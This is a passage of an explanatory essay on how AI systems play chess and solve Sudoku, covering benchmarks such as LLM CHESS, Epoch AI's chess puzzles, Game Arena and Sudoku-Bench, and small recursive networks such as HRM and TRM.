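The public supply of games also mattered less than how developers used it. Every company could download records from Lichess, yet only OpenAI's models showed much skill in these tests. Because OpenAI deliberately selected its games, the effects of data coverage and developer attention are hard to separate. The results do suggest that general progress alone was not enough to produce chess skill, since many capable chat models from 2024 lost to the weakest version of Stockfish, at least with ordinary prompts.

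Imitating people also seems to have limited how strong a general model could become. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on the same selection of games as GPT-4, nearly all the players in that selection were at least as strong as the model, and most were stronger. DeepMind's network also learned from ordinary players' games, but it was trained on Stockfish's labels, which were a much better target than the players' own moves.

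## Chess played by reasoning models

Reasoning models learned to work through problems at length largely from mathematics and programming. Chess can test whether this habit carries over to a game that earns AI companies little money. The habit has partly carried over. In 2025 o3 won every game against an opponent that moved at random, while almost no ordinary chat model could win even once in ten games. By July 2026 a newer OpenAI model had solved 64% of a set of new chess puzzles. But the models remained much weaker at chess than at mathematics or code, and they still made illegal moves.

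### Three checks with different costs

Recent tests often give the model the current board instead of the game record. They usually write it in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which fits a position into one line. The puzzle from OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, in which Black gives up the queen to force checkmate, looks like this (without the last few fields, which cover castling and move counts):

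```
4r1k1/p4ppp/1pq5/5b2/3Q4/P3B3/1P3PPP/2R3K1 b
```

The line lists the board's eight rows from top to bottom. Letters are pieces, with White's in capitals, and digits count empty squares. The "b" means Black moves next. The model no longer has to reconstruct the board from the moves, but it must work out the spatial layout from a string of characters.

A program can check three things about the model's reply:

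- whether the move is legal. Black's rook can't go from e8 to e1, because White's bishop on e3 blocks the way.
- whether the move is good. Black could legally put the queen on f3, where a pawn would take it for nothing. Stockfish can estimate how much worse that is than the best move.
- who wins. Somebody has to play the game to its end, which may take 200 turns and as many requests to the model.

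The third check is by far the most expensive. For *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) paid about $8 per game for o3 at its low reasoning setting and about $23 per game for o1-preview. A game's result is also weak evidence about the quality of any single move, and a model can lose for reasons unrelated to chess.

### Games against random moves

Kolasani and colleagues had each model play Black in 30 games against a program that picks legal moves at random. On its turn, the model could get the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It didn't see earlier moves. It lost if it gave three invalid replies to one request or went through ten exchanges without moving. A game still going after 100 moves by each side counted as a draw.

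Fifteen reasoning models won an average of 45.4% of their games, compared with 0.7% for 29 other models. These averages exclude another 35 models that never finished a game, including Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so the average for all the reasoning models tested would be lower.

Failures to follow the procedure ended 71.9% of the non-reasoning models' games and 24.4% of the reasoning models' games. The non-reasoning models that followed the procedure rarely lost, but they couldn't beat an opponent that played nonsensical moves. Qwen2.5-Max, for example, drew 96.7% of its games and won none.

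The main score in *LLM CHESS* is the share of points, with half a point for a draw, so it can hide the difference between these two kinds of failure. Qwen2.5-Max scored 48.3% without a single checkmate. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 won 23.3% of its games but scored only 31.7%, because it lost 60% of them through invalid replies. In a separate experiment, Kolasani and colleagues combined DeepSeek-R1's suggestions with those of non-reasoning models and had another non-reasoning model write the reply. All the games then ended properly, and the score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%.

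Reasoning models also chose better moves. Kolasani and colleagues used Stockfish to count blunders, moves that cut the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't reason before answering, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at its low reasoning setting and 4.2% at medium. Better instruction-following can't explain these lower blunder rates.

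### An Elo rating for o3

Games against an opponent that plays random moves can't rank models that win every time, so Kolasani and colleagues had the best models play Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its weakest level corresponds to a Chess.com rating of roughly 250, and each further level adds 125 points.

They estimated a model's rating by searching for the number at which the Elo formula predicts exactly as many points as the model scored. For o3 at its low setting, the number is about 723. Against the engine rated 750, for example, the formula predicts

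1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(750 − 723) ÷ 400</sup>) = 0.46 points per game,

or 14.8 points from 32 games. The other rows work in the same way:

| Engine's rating | Games | Points o3 scored | Points predicted at 723 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 33 | 27 | 31.0 |
| 375 | 33 | 24 | 29.1 |
| 500 | 33 | 25 | 25.8 |
| 625 | 33 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| 750 | 32 | 23 | 14.8 |
| 1375 | 33 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 197 | 122.5 | 122.5 |

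The model always played Black, and White wins slightly more often, so Kolasani and colleagues add 35 points to its rating, giving the published figure of 758. The average Chess.com user is rated 611, and the random player is rated −122.

The totals match, but the individual rows fit badly. o3 took 82% of the points against the weakest engine and 72% against the engine rated 750. A real player rated 723 would do much better against the first and much worse against the second. One possible reason for o3's small drop is that Kolasani and colleagues counted a timeout as a loss in these games, and OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes failed to answer within ten minutes. Such losses would lower o3's score against weak and strong engines alike. If they were common, o3 played above a 758 level whenever it did answer, though clearly not well enough to challenge an engine rated 1375.

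### Changes to the format

Kolasani and colleagues also varied how two small reasoning models received the game, again with 30 games against the random player for each version. The figures are shares of points:

| Version | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
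| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Standard test plus the previous moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |

Two changes improved o4-mini's results without teaching it any chess. Putting the information in the prompt gained 23 points, and raising the reasoning setting from low to high gained slightly more in the larger set of games that Kolasani and colleagues also report.

Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini lost 27 points and o4-mini lost 8, though over 30 games a drop of 8 could be luck. Giving o4-mini the previous moves hardly changed its score but cut its blunder rate from 11.2% to 1.6%. The standard test leaves out previous moves, so it probably makes some models look more prone to blunders than they are. Kolasani and colleagues left them out partly because chess engines can play without them and partly because including them confused some models in early trials.

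### Puzzles that a program generated

A puzzle costs far less than a game, because the model makes only one move. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions that a program made as follows:

1. It plays the first six moves of a game at random, for both sides, which takes the game away from familiar openings.
2. Stockfish continues the game at a randomly chosen strength, so it makes mistakes like a weaker player.
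3. Stockfish at full strength looks through the finished game for positions with one clearly best move that the weaker version missed.
4. The program throws out positions where the best move takes an undefended piece, or takes a piece with a less valuable one, since these are usually too easy.

About one game in five yields a puzzle. The queen sacrifice above would pass step 4, because Black gives up a queen for a defended rook. The positions appear nowhere else, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The model gets the FEN line and has to name the best move.

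In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. In July 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that collects benchmark results, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first among 55 models, with 64.0%.

Epoch AI also gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five human players rated between 1700 and 2400. Two solved 75%, and the others solved 50%, 47% and 40%. Ratings did not predict these scores well, as a player rated 2265 solved 50% and one rated 2035 solved 75%, but 20 puzzles are too few to rank the players. Their puzzles were also slightly harder than the full set, and AI models score 5.4 points lower on them on average. Even after subtracting this difference, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would put it above three of the five players. Under Epoch AI's usual settings, it could use up to a million tokens per puzzle, while the players whose times Epoch AI recorded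 took between two and seven minutes.

The model scores above come from the first version of the benchmark. Epoch AI released a second version on 14 October 2026 and reran every model it could. An outside audit had found that several configurations of Claude often used up their tokens without submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. The new version asks a model that runs out of budget for an immediate answer. It also uses an exact comparison instead of a language model to extract the answers. Epoch AI describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable. The rise in scores in 2026 therefore remains after the correction, but small gaps between models in the first version mean little.

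### Familiar and unfamiliar boards

New positions may still resemble those in a model's training data. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) sorted 1,500 positions by how close that resemblance probably is. A third came from openings that each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third arose after ten random moves by each side and appeared nowhere in that database. For the final third, a program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which produces boards that no normal game would reach.

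The figures below are average centipawn losses, which measure how much worse a move is than the best one, in hundredths of a pawn, as judged by Stockfish. A perfect move scores 0. The loss is capped at 1,000, which is also the penalty for an illegal move. Some of the GPT-5 figures are calculated from percentages that Pleiss and colleagues report.

| Model and reasoning setting | Common openings | After random moves | Random boards |
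|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, off | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Every model gets worse from left to right. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the common openings and 51.6% of the random boards, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 2.2% and 72.0%. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their best evidence that models haven't properly learned the rules, because the rules are the same on every board. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude because the study also counted moves in unreadable notation as illegal. These occurred in 14.4% of Claude's answers and make up nearly half of its illegal moves. The pattern held when Pleiss and colleagues repeated the analysis with the moves each model gave in a second notation.

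This strongly supports data coverage as one cause of good play, but it is weaker support for the paper's larger conclusion that reasoning mainly amplifies what models have memorised. Pleiss and colleagues infer this from the gain per 1,000 tokens, which is largest in the common openings. But GPT-5 generated about five times as many tokens on the random boards, and later tokens in a long chain may contribute less than early ones. Per position, reasoning cut GPT-5's loss by 77% in the common openings, 85% after random moves and 65% on the random boards. If reasoning only helped models retrieve familiar positions, the cut should not be largest after random moves.

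The same problem affects the finding that progress has slowed. Average loss fell by 33% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by only 14% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the second comparison uses GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, the average falls by about 76%. Progress had slowed in what the models could do without reasoning first, and companies no longer expect people to use them that way on hard problems.

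The two GPT-5 settings use the same model, so the difference between them comes from longer reasoning, not from extra chess data in training. The table doesn't show whether OpenAI included chess among the problems on which GPT-5 learned to reason this way. Random boards may also be harder than openings, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge, and they had no human players for comparison.

### Ratings from different leaderboards

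In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched Game Arena, a public platform where AI models play each other. According to Chessdom, models in Game Arena's first chess ranking received only text, with no tools and no validation of their moves, and each pair met more than 40 times. o3 won the platform's opening exhibition, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final. The chess columnist McShane (2025) prints the final in *LLM chess*. Both models played a well-known opening for about ten moves. Then o3 left its queen where a bishop could take it, and four moves later Grok 4 lost its own queen to a knight fork. McShane calls the standard of play woeful, but also a huge step forward from two years earlier, because most games in the exhibition ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

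In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two ratings. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, calls this a significant increase over the Gemini 2.5 models, which had played in the exhibition. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro led another leaderboard with a rating of 1149, compared with 1119 for GPT-5.5 and 1029 for GPT-5.4, according to *ChessBench* (2026). *ChessBench* is a summary of that leaderboard with text written by Claude, so its figures are second-hand and its conclusions need particular care.

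The summary argues that models play badly because they lose track of the board and make illegal moves. The leaderboard measures this with a coherence score, which multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the highest coherence score, 0.915, but ranks fourth by rating, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first with a coherence score of 0.810. Illegal moves evidently lose games, but they can't be the whole reason for the weak results. The summary also reports that giving one Claude Opus model a list of legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%, so about a quarter of its moves were still illegal.

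Gemini 3.1 Pro has a chess rating of 1149 on one site, which seems to be the level of a casual player, and 1874 on another, the AI Chess Leaderboard, according to an April issue of The Aggregate Digest. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1874 would score about 98% of the points against a player rated 1149.

The ratings don't contradict each other, because the Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating on a leaderboard would leave its predictions unchanged. Each site therefore has to set its scale by assigning a rating to some opponent, and the sites choose different opponents. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues Kolasani and colleagues' test, uses Dragon 1's estimated ratings on Chess.com. According to the leaderboard, even Chess.com ratings can't be compared with those of FIDE, the international chess federation.

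The harness also affects the result. Sites differ in whether they list the legal moves, show earlier moves or end the game at the first illegal move. The experiments with o4-mini show how much such choices can matter. o3's rating of 758 can't be compared directly with the rating of about 1750 that Acher gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023, because Acher's program supplied the full game record, which Kolasani and colleagues withheld.

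Progress is therefore easiest to see when the same group tests old and new models in the same way. Models made large gains on both Epoch AI's puzzles and Game Arena between 2025 and 2026.

### Direct training on chess

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) ran more than 800 games among 13 language models. No language model beat their human benchmark, Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players and is rated about 1600 on Lichess, although most received a list of legal moves. The reasoning models o3, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. When the models had to move without reasoning first, nearly all played badly. Liu and colleagues then trained a small model to see how much of this weakness training could correct.

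The limit on reply length may have hurt the reasoning models too. Liu and colleagues allowed them 16,384 tokens per reply, but in the study by Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-5 used almost 17,000 on average for each random board.

For the training experiment, they took Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that ranked almost last. They trained it in three stages:

1. It imitated conversations about chess, which cover the rules and common tactics.
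2. It imitated selected reasoning and moves from games that other models had played on ChessArena.
3. It chose moves itself, and Stockfish's verdicts supplied the reward. This is reinforcement learning with a checker, as in the four-by-four Sudoku example, except that an engine's estimate takes the place of a certain answer.

The trained model became the best of all the non-reasoning models that received a list of legal moves, ahead of much larger commercial ones, and came close to some leading reasoning models. It also got better at naming the legal moves of a given piece, which the researchers hadn't trained it to do. (They report gains in mathematics and programming as well, a kind of transfer that other groups have studied more carefully with generated puzzles.)

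A university and a company team could therefore do for chess what Karpathy said outsiders could do for any checkable task. The result supports Wei's training claim, but two of the three stages were imitation, so the gain doesn't show how much the checker contributed. The model also still didn't beat Maia-1100, whereas DeepMind's specialised network played far better with about a thirtieth of the parameters.

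### General capability, data and attention

None of these studies reports that a developer disclosed using chess in reinforcement learning. Kelly's article celebrating Gemini's gains doesn't mention whether or how Google trained the models for chess. It notes that their visible reasoning refers to familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. Models can learn these ideas from chess books and websites, so this doesn't show whether Google used chess in reinforcement learning.

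The first reasoning models provide the best evidence that chess ability improved without developers targeting it. Several companies' models began to beat the random player at about the same time, between late 2024 and spring 2025, before Game Arena provided a public scoreboard for chess. Saplin, in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, wrote in September 2025 that reasoning models had "opened a new chapter" and that GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player. The evidence is weaker for the 2026 gains, because Google DeepMind helps to run Game Arena and any laboratory could connect Stockfish to its training, as Liu and colleagues did.

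Kolasani and colleagues compared the models' chess ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and found a correlation of 0.686. The p-value was 0.0888, above the usual threshold for significance, and the two figures together imply a sample of only seven model configurations. Only eight configurations received a chess rating, so at least five of the seven must have been o3-mini or o4-mini at different reasoning settings. The correlation may mostly reflect these models doing better at both chess and programming when they reason for longer.

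General capability alone can't be sufficient for strong chess, because models' chess didn't improve in step with their other skills. OpenAI's o1 outperformed 89% of competitors on the programming site Codeforces and solved 74% of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition at its first attempt. The newer o3, at its low setting, was only somewhat better than the average Chess.com user. These rankings aren't directly comparable, since people who enter programming contests are a more select group than people who play chess online, but o3 is well above average as a programmer.

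Having chess in the training data isn't enough to make a model play well either. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo 22.9% and Claude 3 Opus 7.2%, although all three could have been trained on the same chess websites and none was a reasoning model. OpenAI's selection of game records for pretraining may explain part of the gap. Yet even models with a lot of chess in their data seem to have learned common positions much better than the rules that apply to all positions.

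Models stayed weak at chess even though engines were available to check their moves, so being easy to verify isn't enough by itself to make models good at a task. This doesn't contradict Wei's claim about training, because the weak models are not known to have trained against an engine. There is also still time for his forecast to come true.

One explanation that fits the evidence is that reasoning skill from other subjects took models from hopeless to roughly average at chess, and knowledge of chess determined how far each one got beyond that. It is unclear how much of the rise in 2026 came from training on chess itself.

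## Sudoku, its variants and small networks trained to solve them

As Wei noted, a finished Sudoku is trivial to check, whereas chess engines can only estimate whether a move is good. But in the first half of 2025, leading language models solved almost no hard 9×9 puzzles when they had to reason in text. That June, a Singapore company published a network with 27 million parameters that solved 55% of a collection of very difficult puzzles. By October, a researcher at Samsung had reached 87% with an even smaller network.

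### Checking, deducing and guessing

The four-by-four puzzle from the first section has this solution:

```
1 2 | 3 4
3 4 | 1 2
----+----
2 1 | 4 3
4 3 | 2 1
```

Checking it means looking at twelve rows, columns and boxes. An ordinary 9×9 grid has 27, so checking one takes only slightly longer.

This puzzle is also easy to solve, because the rules always force at least one digit. The third row started as `. 1 | . 3`, so it lacked 2 and 4. The first column already had a 4, so the row had to begin with 2. In hard 9×9 puzzles, simple deductions like this run out. The solver then has to guess a digit and follow the consequences, and a wrong guess may not cause a conflict until many cells later. Each guess can lead to further guesses, so the possibilities multiply.

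Computers can guess very fast, and a short program is enough:

```
solve(grid):
    find an empty cell; if there is none, the puzzle is solved
    for each digit from 1 to 9:
        if the digit is not yet in the cell's row, column or box:
            write the digit and call solve(grid)
            if that solved the puzzle, stop
    empty the cell again and report failure
```

More sophisticated solvers need fewer guesses. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026), a general-purpose logic solver finished every 9×9 puzzle in the test set within a few seconds.

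A language model can therefore solve a Sudoku by reasoning its way to the digits in text, or by writing a program like the one above and running it. If the puzzle has unfamiliar rules, the model first has to understand them, whichever method it uses. A score means little unless we know whether the model could run code and whether the rules were new to it.

In mid-2025, models still found it very hard to solve Sudoku by reasoning in text. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) tested general-purpose models on 1,000 ordinary puzzles and reasoning models on 10, and none produced a correct solution. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote intermediate steps until they ran out of room, without giving a final grid. Models tended to turn to code or to the guess-and-backtrack search a program would use, unless the prompt told them to use logical rules.

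### Hand-made puzzles with unusual rules

Sakana AI, a Japanese research company, built a benchmark to test whether models can reason about rules they haven't seen before. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) describes its 100 puzzles, of which 15 are 4×4, 15 are 6×6 and 70 are 9×9. Most are variants, which add to or replace the ordinary rules. The hosts of *Cracking the Cryptic*, a YouTube channel about puzzles, chose 50 of the 9×9 puzzles. Another 20 are difficult ordinary Sudokus from Nikoli, the company that popularised Sudoku in the 1980s. The hardest puzzles can take a person hours of analysis before they can place the first digit.

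Models receive each puzzle as text, with the rules in words and the position of every line or dot as coordinates. Seely and colleagues tested them without code or other tools in two modes. In the single-answer mode, the model submits the whole grid at once. In the step-by-step mode, it commits to at least one digit per reply and then sees the updated board, and the first wrong digit ends the attempt. Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details* gives "r1c1: 5" as an example of the reply format, meaning a 5 in row 1, column 1.

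These were some of the results in May 2025:

| Model | 4×4, single answer | 6×6, single answer | 9×9, single answer | All, single answer | All, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 73.3% | 6.7% | 2.9% | 14.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | – |
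| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each model attempted each puzzle once, so a single 4×4 puzzle is worth almost seven points in its column. Because scores in the two modes were similar, Seely and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the first logical breakthrough. But in the step-by-step mode, a model can't correct a digit once it has committed to it, which could cancel out some of the benefit of seeing an updated board.

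The models most often failed by confidently presenting a wrong solution. Some claimed instead that the puzzle lacked information, probably because many variants start with few digits or none, while an ordinary 9×9 Sudoku needs at least 17 starting digits. Seely and colleagues suggest that models found the variants confusing because they had seen far fewer of them in training, which supports the data-coverage explanation, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

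### Finding the way into one variant

*Ascension*, one of the benchmark's puzzles, starts with an empty grid. The ordinary rules apply, the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base, and cells a chess knight's move apart can't contain the same digit.

One circle is in row 4, column 6. Its digit must also appear somewhere in the box above:

```
          column 4   column 5   column 6
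row 1        ?          ?          C
row 2        A          K          C
row 3        K          A          C
---------------------------------------
row 4        .          .       (circle)
```

The cells marked C share a column with the circle, and those marked K are a knight's move away. The cells marked A are on the circle's arrow, so their digits must be smaller than the circled one. Only the two cells marked "?" remain. Both lie on the arrow of another circle, so that circle must contain a larger digit.

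The same argument shows that the digits in five circles increase from the lower left of the grid to the upper right. The second circle's digit is the sum of two digits on its arrow, one of which equals the first circle's digit, which is also the sum of two digits. The second circle's digit is therefore the sum of three different digits, so it is at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Three larger circled digits follow it, so it is at most 6. It must therefore be 6, and the next three are 7, 8 and 9.

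An expert found this argument in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in about 35. No language model in the test made progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the rules correctly but soon resorted to guessing, which is hopeless when all 81 cells are empty.

The short program above wouldn't help either, because it checks only rows, columns and boxes. More than 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> completed grids satisfy those rules, and the program would return the first one it found, whether or not the arrows added up. Someone has to understand the extra rules and write a test for each before the search becomes useful. This is easy for arrows and knight's moves, and Seely and colleagues expect models with tools to solve *Ascension* without difficulty.

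Other puzzles are harder to translate into code. In one, the solver must find a rat's route through a maze of teleporters. In another, the solver must break the normal Sudoku rules, so a standard program would reject the correct answer.

### Scores after the launch

Later results are available only second-hand. The newsletter Generative AI Art reported that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved 33% of the benchmark, about twice the previous best. It also called GPT-5 the first AI to solve a full 9×9 Sudoku. This second claim can't be right as stated, because o3-mini's 2.9% at launch amounts to two of the 70 puzzles.

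In March 2026, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark results, still listed GPT-5 as the leader on the 9×9 puzzles in the step-by-step mode, with 25.7%, or 18 of the 70 puzzles. Since 20 of the 70 are ordinary Sudokus, the score doesn't show that GPT-5 could solve even one 9×9 variant. It also probably understates what newer models can do.

Seely and colleagues chose the puzzles to test reasoning without tools and published no scores with tools, so the benchmark can't show how many of a model's failures a programming tool would prevent. They suggested a separate set of puzzles for models that can run code.

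Models also improved at other logic puzzles. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Models from before late 2024 solved almost nothing, and o3 solved 3.0% in early 2025. Scores began to rise sharply around November 2025, with the GPT-5 family and other reasoning models. A rise across many kinds of puzzle points to better general reasoning, but training on logic puzzles as a group could also explain it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about GPT-5's training to distinguish between the two explanations.

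### Two thousand hours of expert commentary

Along with the benchmark, Sakana AI released data that could help models learn to solve it. The data come from videos by *Cracking the Cryptic*, whose hosts explain each deduction aloud as they work and have both represented the UK at world puzzle championships. Sakana AI (2025) reports more than 2,000 hours of transcripts from over 2,500 videos, about 10 million words, and roughly 2 million solving actions, such as placing a digit or colouring a cell. A machine-learning model extracted the actions from the video frames, so some may be wrong.

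The company argues that such material was scarce because people rarely write down the reasoning behind what they publish. A puzzle book gives the solution but not the solver's false starts, and paying experts to record their thoughts would be very expensive. In this case, thousands of hours of such material already existed, but only as speech and video.

Sakana AI released the data explicitly for training, so Sudoku variants no longer lacked examples. The scores above don't show whether any laboratory has used the transcripts. If one has, its scores may be contaminated, because the benchmark's puzzles also appeared on the channel.

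### Sudoku-Extreme and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

While Sakana AI was testing general models on new rules, other researchers trained networks only on ordinary Sudoku. For *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of more than four million puzzles, including many that enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. They needed harder puzzles because simple techniques solve every puzzle in the most widely used research collection, and puzzles with only 17 starting digits are often easier than they look.

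One measure of a puzzle's difficulty is how often a good solving program has to abandon a guess. The average is 22 times per puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme and 0.45 in Sudoku-Bench. The Sudoku-Bench figure presumably covers only its ordinary puzzles, since the program doesn't handle variant rules. Sudoku-Extreme is therefore hard because it requires a lot of search under familiar rules, whereas Sudoku-Bench is hard because it requires insight into new ones.

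The network trained on 1,000 puzzles with their solutions. Wang and colleagues also reshuffled these puzzles to make more, much as ARC teams had done with rotations and colour swaps. In the small puzzle, for instance, they could exchange all the 1s and 4s, then swap the upper and lower halves:

```
Original        1s and 4s exchanged    Halves swapped as well
1 . | . 4       4 . | . 1              . 4 | . 3
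. . | 1 .       . . | 4 .              1 . | . .
----+----       ----+----              ----+----
. 1 | . 3       . 4 | . 3              4 . | . 1
4 . | . .       1 . | . .              . . | 4 .
```

These are three different puzzles to a network. It was therefore trained on more than 1,000 grids, all derived from 1,000 originals. Wang and colleagues kept every reshuffled version of a training puzzle out of the test set.

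The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two parts that repeatedly update their internal states. One updates often and is meant to handle details, while the other updates less often and is meant to plan. After a round of updates the model produces a full grid, then starts another round from where it stopped.

HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini scored 0%, as did an ordinary transformer of HRM's size given the same training. The paper's abstract mentions "nearly perfect performance" on complex Sudoku alongside 1,000 training examples, but the near-perfect results required 3.8 million training puzzles.

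### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM to a single network with two layers. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps three things: the puzzle, its current answer, and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. People can't read the notes as a grid. TRM solves a Sudoku as follows:

1. It starts with the printed digits, a placeholder answer and placeholder notes.
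2. The network combines the puzzle, the answer and the notes to produce new notes. It does this six times.
3. The same network uses the answer and the latest notes to produce a new answer.
4. It carries out steps 2 and 3 three times in all, which completes one round.
5. The next round starts from the latest answer and notes. After 16 rounds, the final answer is the solution.

The small network therefore runs 336 times on each puzzle. During training, the program compares the answer with the known solution after every round and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has, including a wrong one. A language model can also revise its work, but only by writing more text, and any mistake remains in the text.

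Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku and ARC. For Sudoku, she made 1,000 shuffled versions of each of the 1,000 training puzzles, and training took less than 36 hours on one graphics processor. The table includes TRM with and without attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate different parts of their input.

| System | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
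|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | Not disclosed | 0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (19 million on ARC) | 87.4% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Chollet and colleagues gave TRM first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards for the results of its seven-million-parameter version. The version that did best on Sudoku did much worse on ARC and solved none of the 30 by 30 mazes in another test.

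Increasing the network from two layers to four lowered its accuracy on Sudoku from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop to overfitting on so few puzzles.

The comparison with language models needs care because they hadn't trained on this collection and couldn't run code, whereas the small networks had trained for nothing else. A conventional solver would also beat every system in the table. The result is still striking because the small networks started from random weights and learned a solving procedure from puzzles and solutions alone.

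### Why the hierarchical model worked

Wang and colleagues credited HRM's success to its two-speed design, which they modelled on the brain. ARC Prize tested this by changing one component at a time. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2, compared with the 41% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks that had attracted attention. The experiments then used the public tasks:

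- Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, inside the same training procedure, cost only about 5 points.
- Letting the model revise its answer once instead of not at all added 13 points. Going from one round to eight doubled the score.
- Training with up to 16 rounds raised accuracy by more than 15 points even when the model had only one round at test time. Most of the benefit came from learning to revise, not from extra time to answer.
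- Using 30 reshuffled versions of each task instead of 1,000 cost about 4 points.

The same seems to be true of Sudoku. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a transformer that revised its answers but had no hierarchy solved 51.4% of 500 held-out Sudoku-Extreme puzzles at its best point in training, close to HRM's 55%. But its performance was unstable, and with further training it dropped to 25.4%.

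ARC Prize also found that HRM had learned little about ARC in general. When it answers, the model gets one input grid and a code identifying the task, but not the task's demonstrations, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that code. It therefore trains on the demonstrations of the tasks it will be tested on, though not on their test answers. When ARC Prize removed all other tasks from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. This makes HRM similar to CompressARC, which trains on each puzzle separately.

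TRM has the same limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy fell to zero when a blank or random code replaced the identification code. A person who has solved a hundred ARC tasks can attempt a new one immediately, but these networks need further training first.

### A reusable method and narrow networks

HRM is narrow even within Sudoku. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) shows that it can fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell. On another easy puzzle, with one row missing, it found the right answer in the first two rounds and then changed it to a wrong one. HRM had trained only on puzzles as hard as those in the test, so it had never learned to leave a nearly finished grid alone. A person who could solve the hard puzzles would not fail like this, which suggests HRM hadn't learned the rules the way people do.

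The training method is more general than the networks it produces. The same method worked on Sudoku, mazes and ARC, but each puzzle type needed its own training run, and the best design for one did poorly on another.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) soon improved on TRM with a network of only 800,000 parameters, again trained on 1,000 puzzles, that solved 99.999% of the 422,786 test puzzles. The network keeps a list of possible digits for every cell and learns which ones to cross out. When it gets stuck, it guesses, and if it detects a contradiction, it starts the puzzle again. In 1.27 million attempts it gave only four wrong answers, and otherwise it either solved the puzzle or gave no answer. This was partly because the researchers built in the structure of a conventional solver, which left the network less to learn.

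These results support the developer-attention explanation. A few research groups, using modest computers and no general-purpose model, raised scores on Sudoku-Extreme from 0% to nearly 100% in about a year. Karpathy said outsiders could do this with a checkable task. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) discusses at least seven related designs, so small-network researchers no longer neglect this kind of puzzle.

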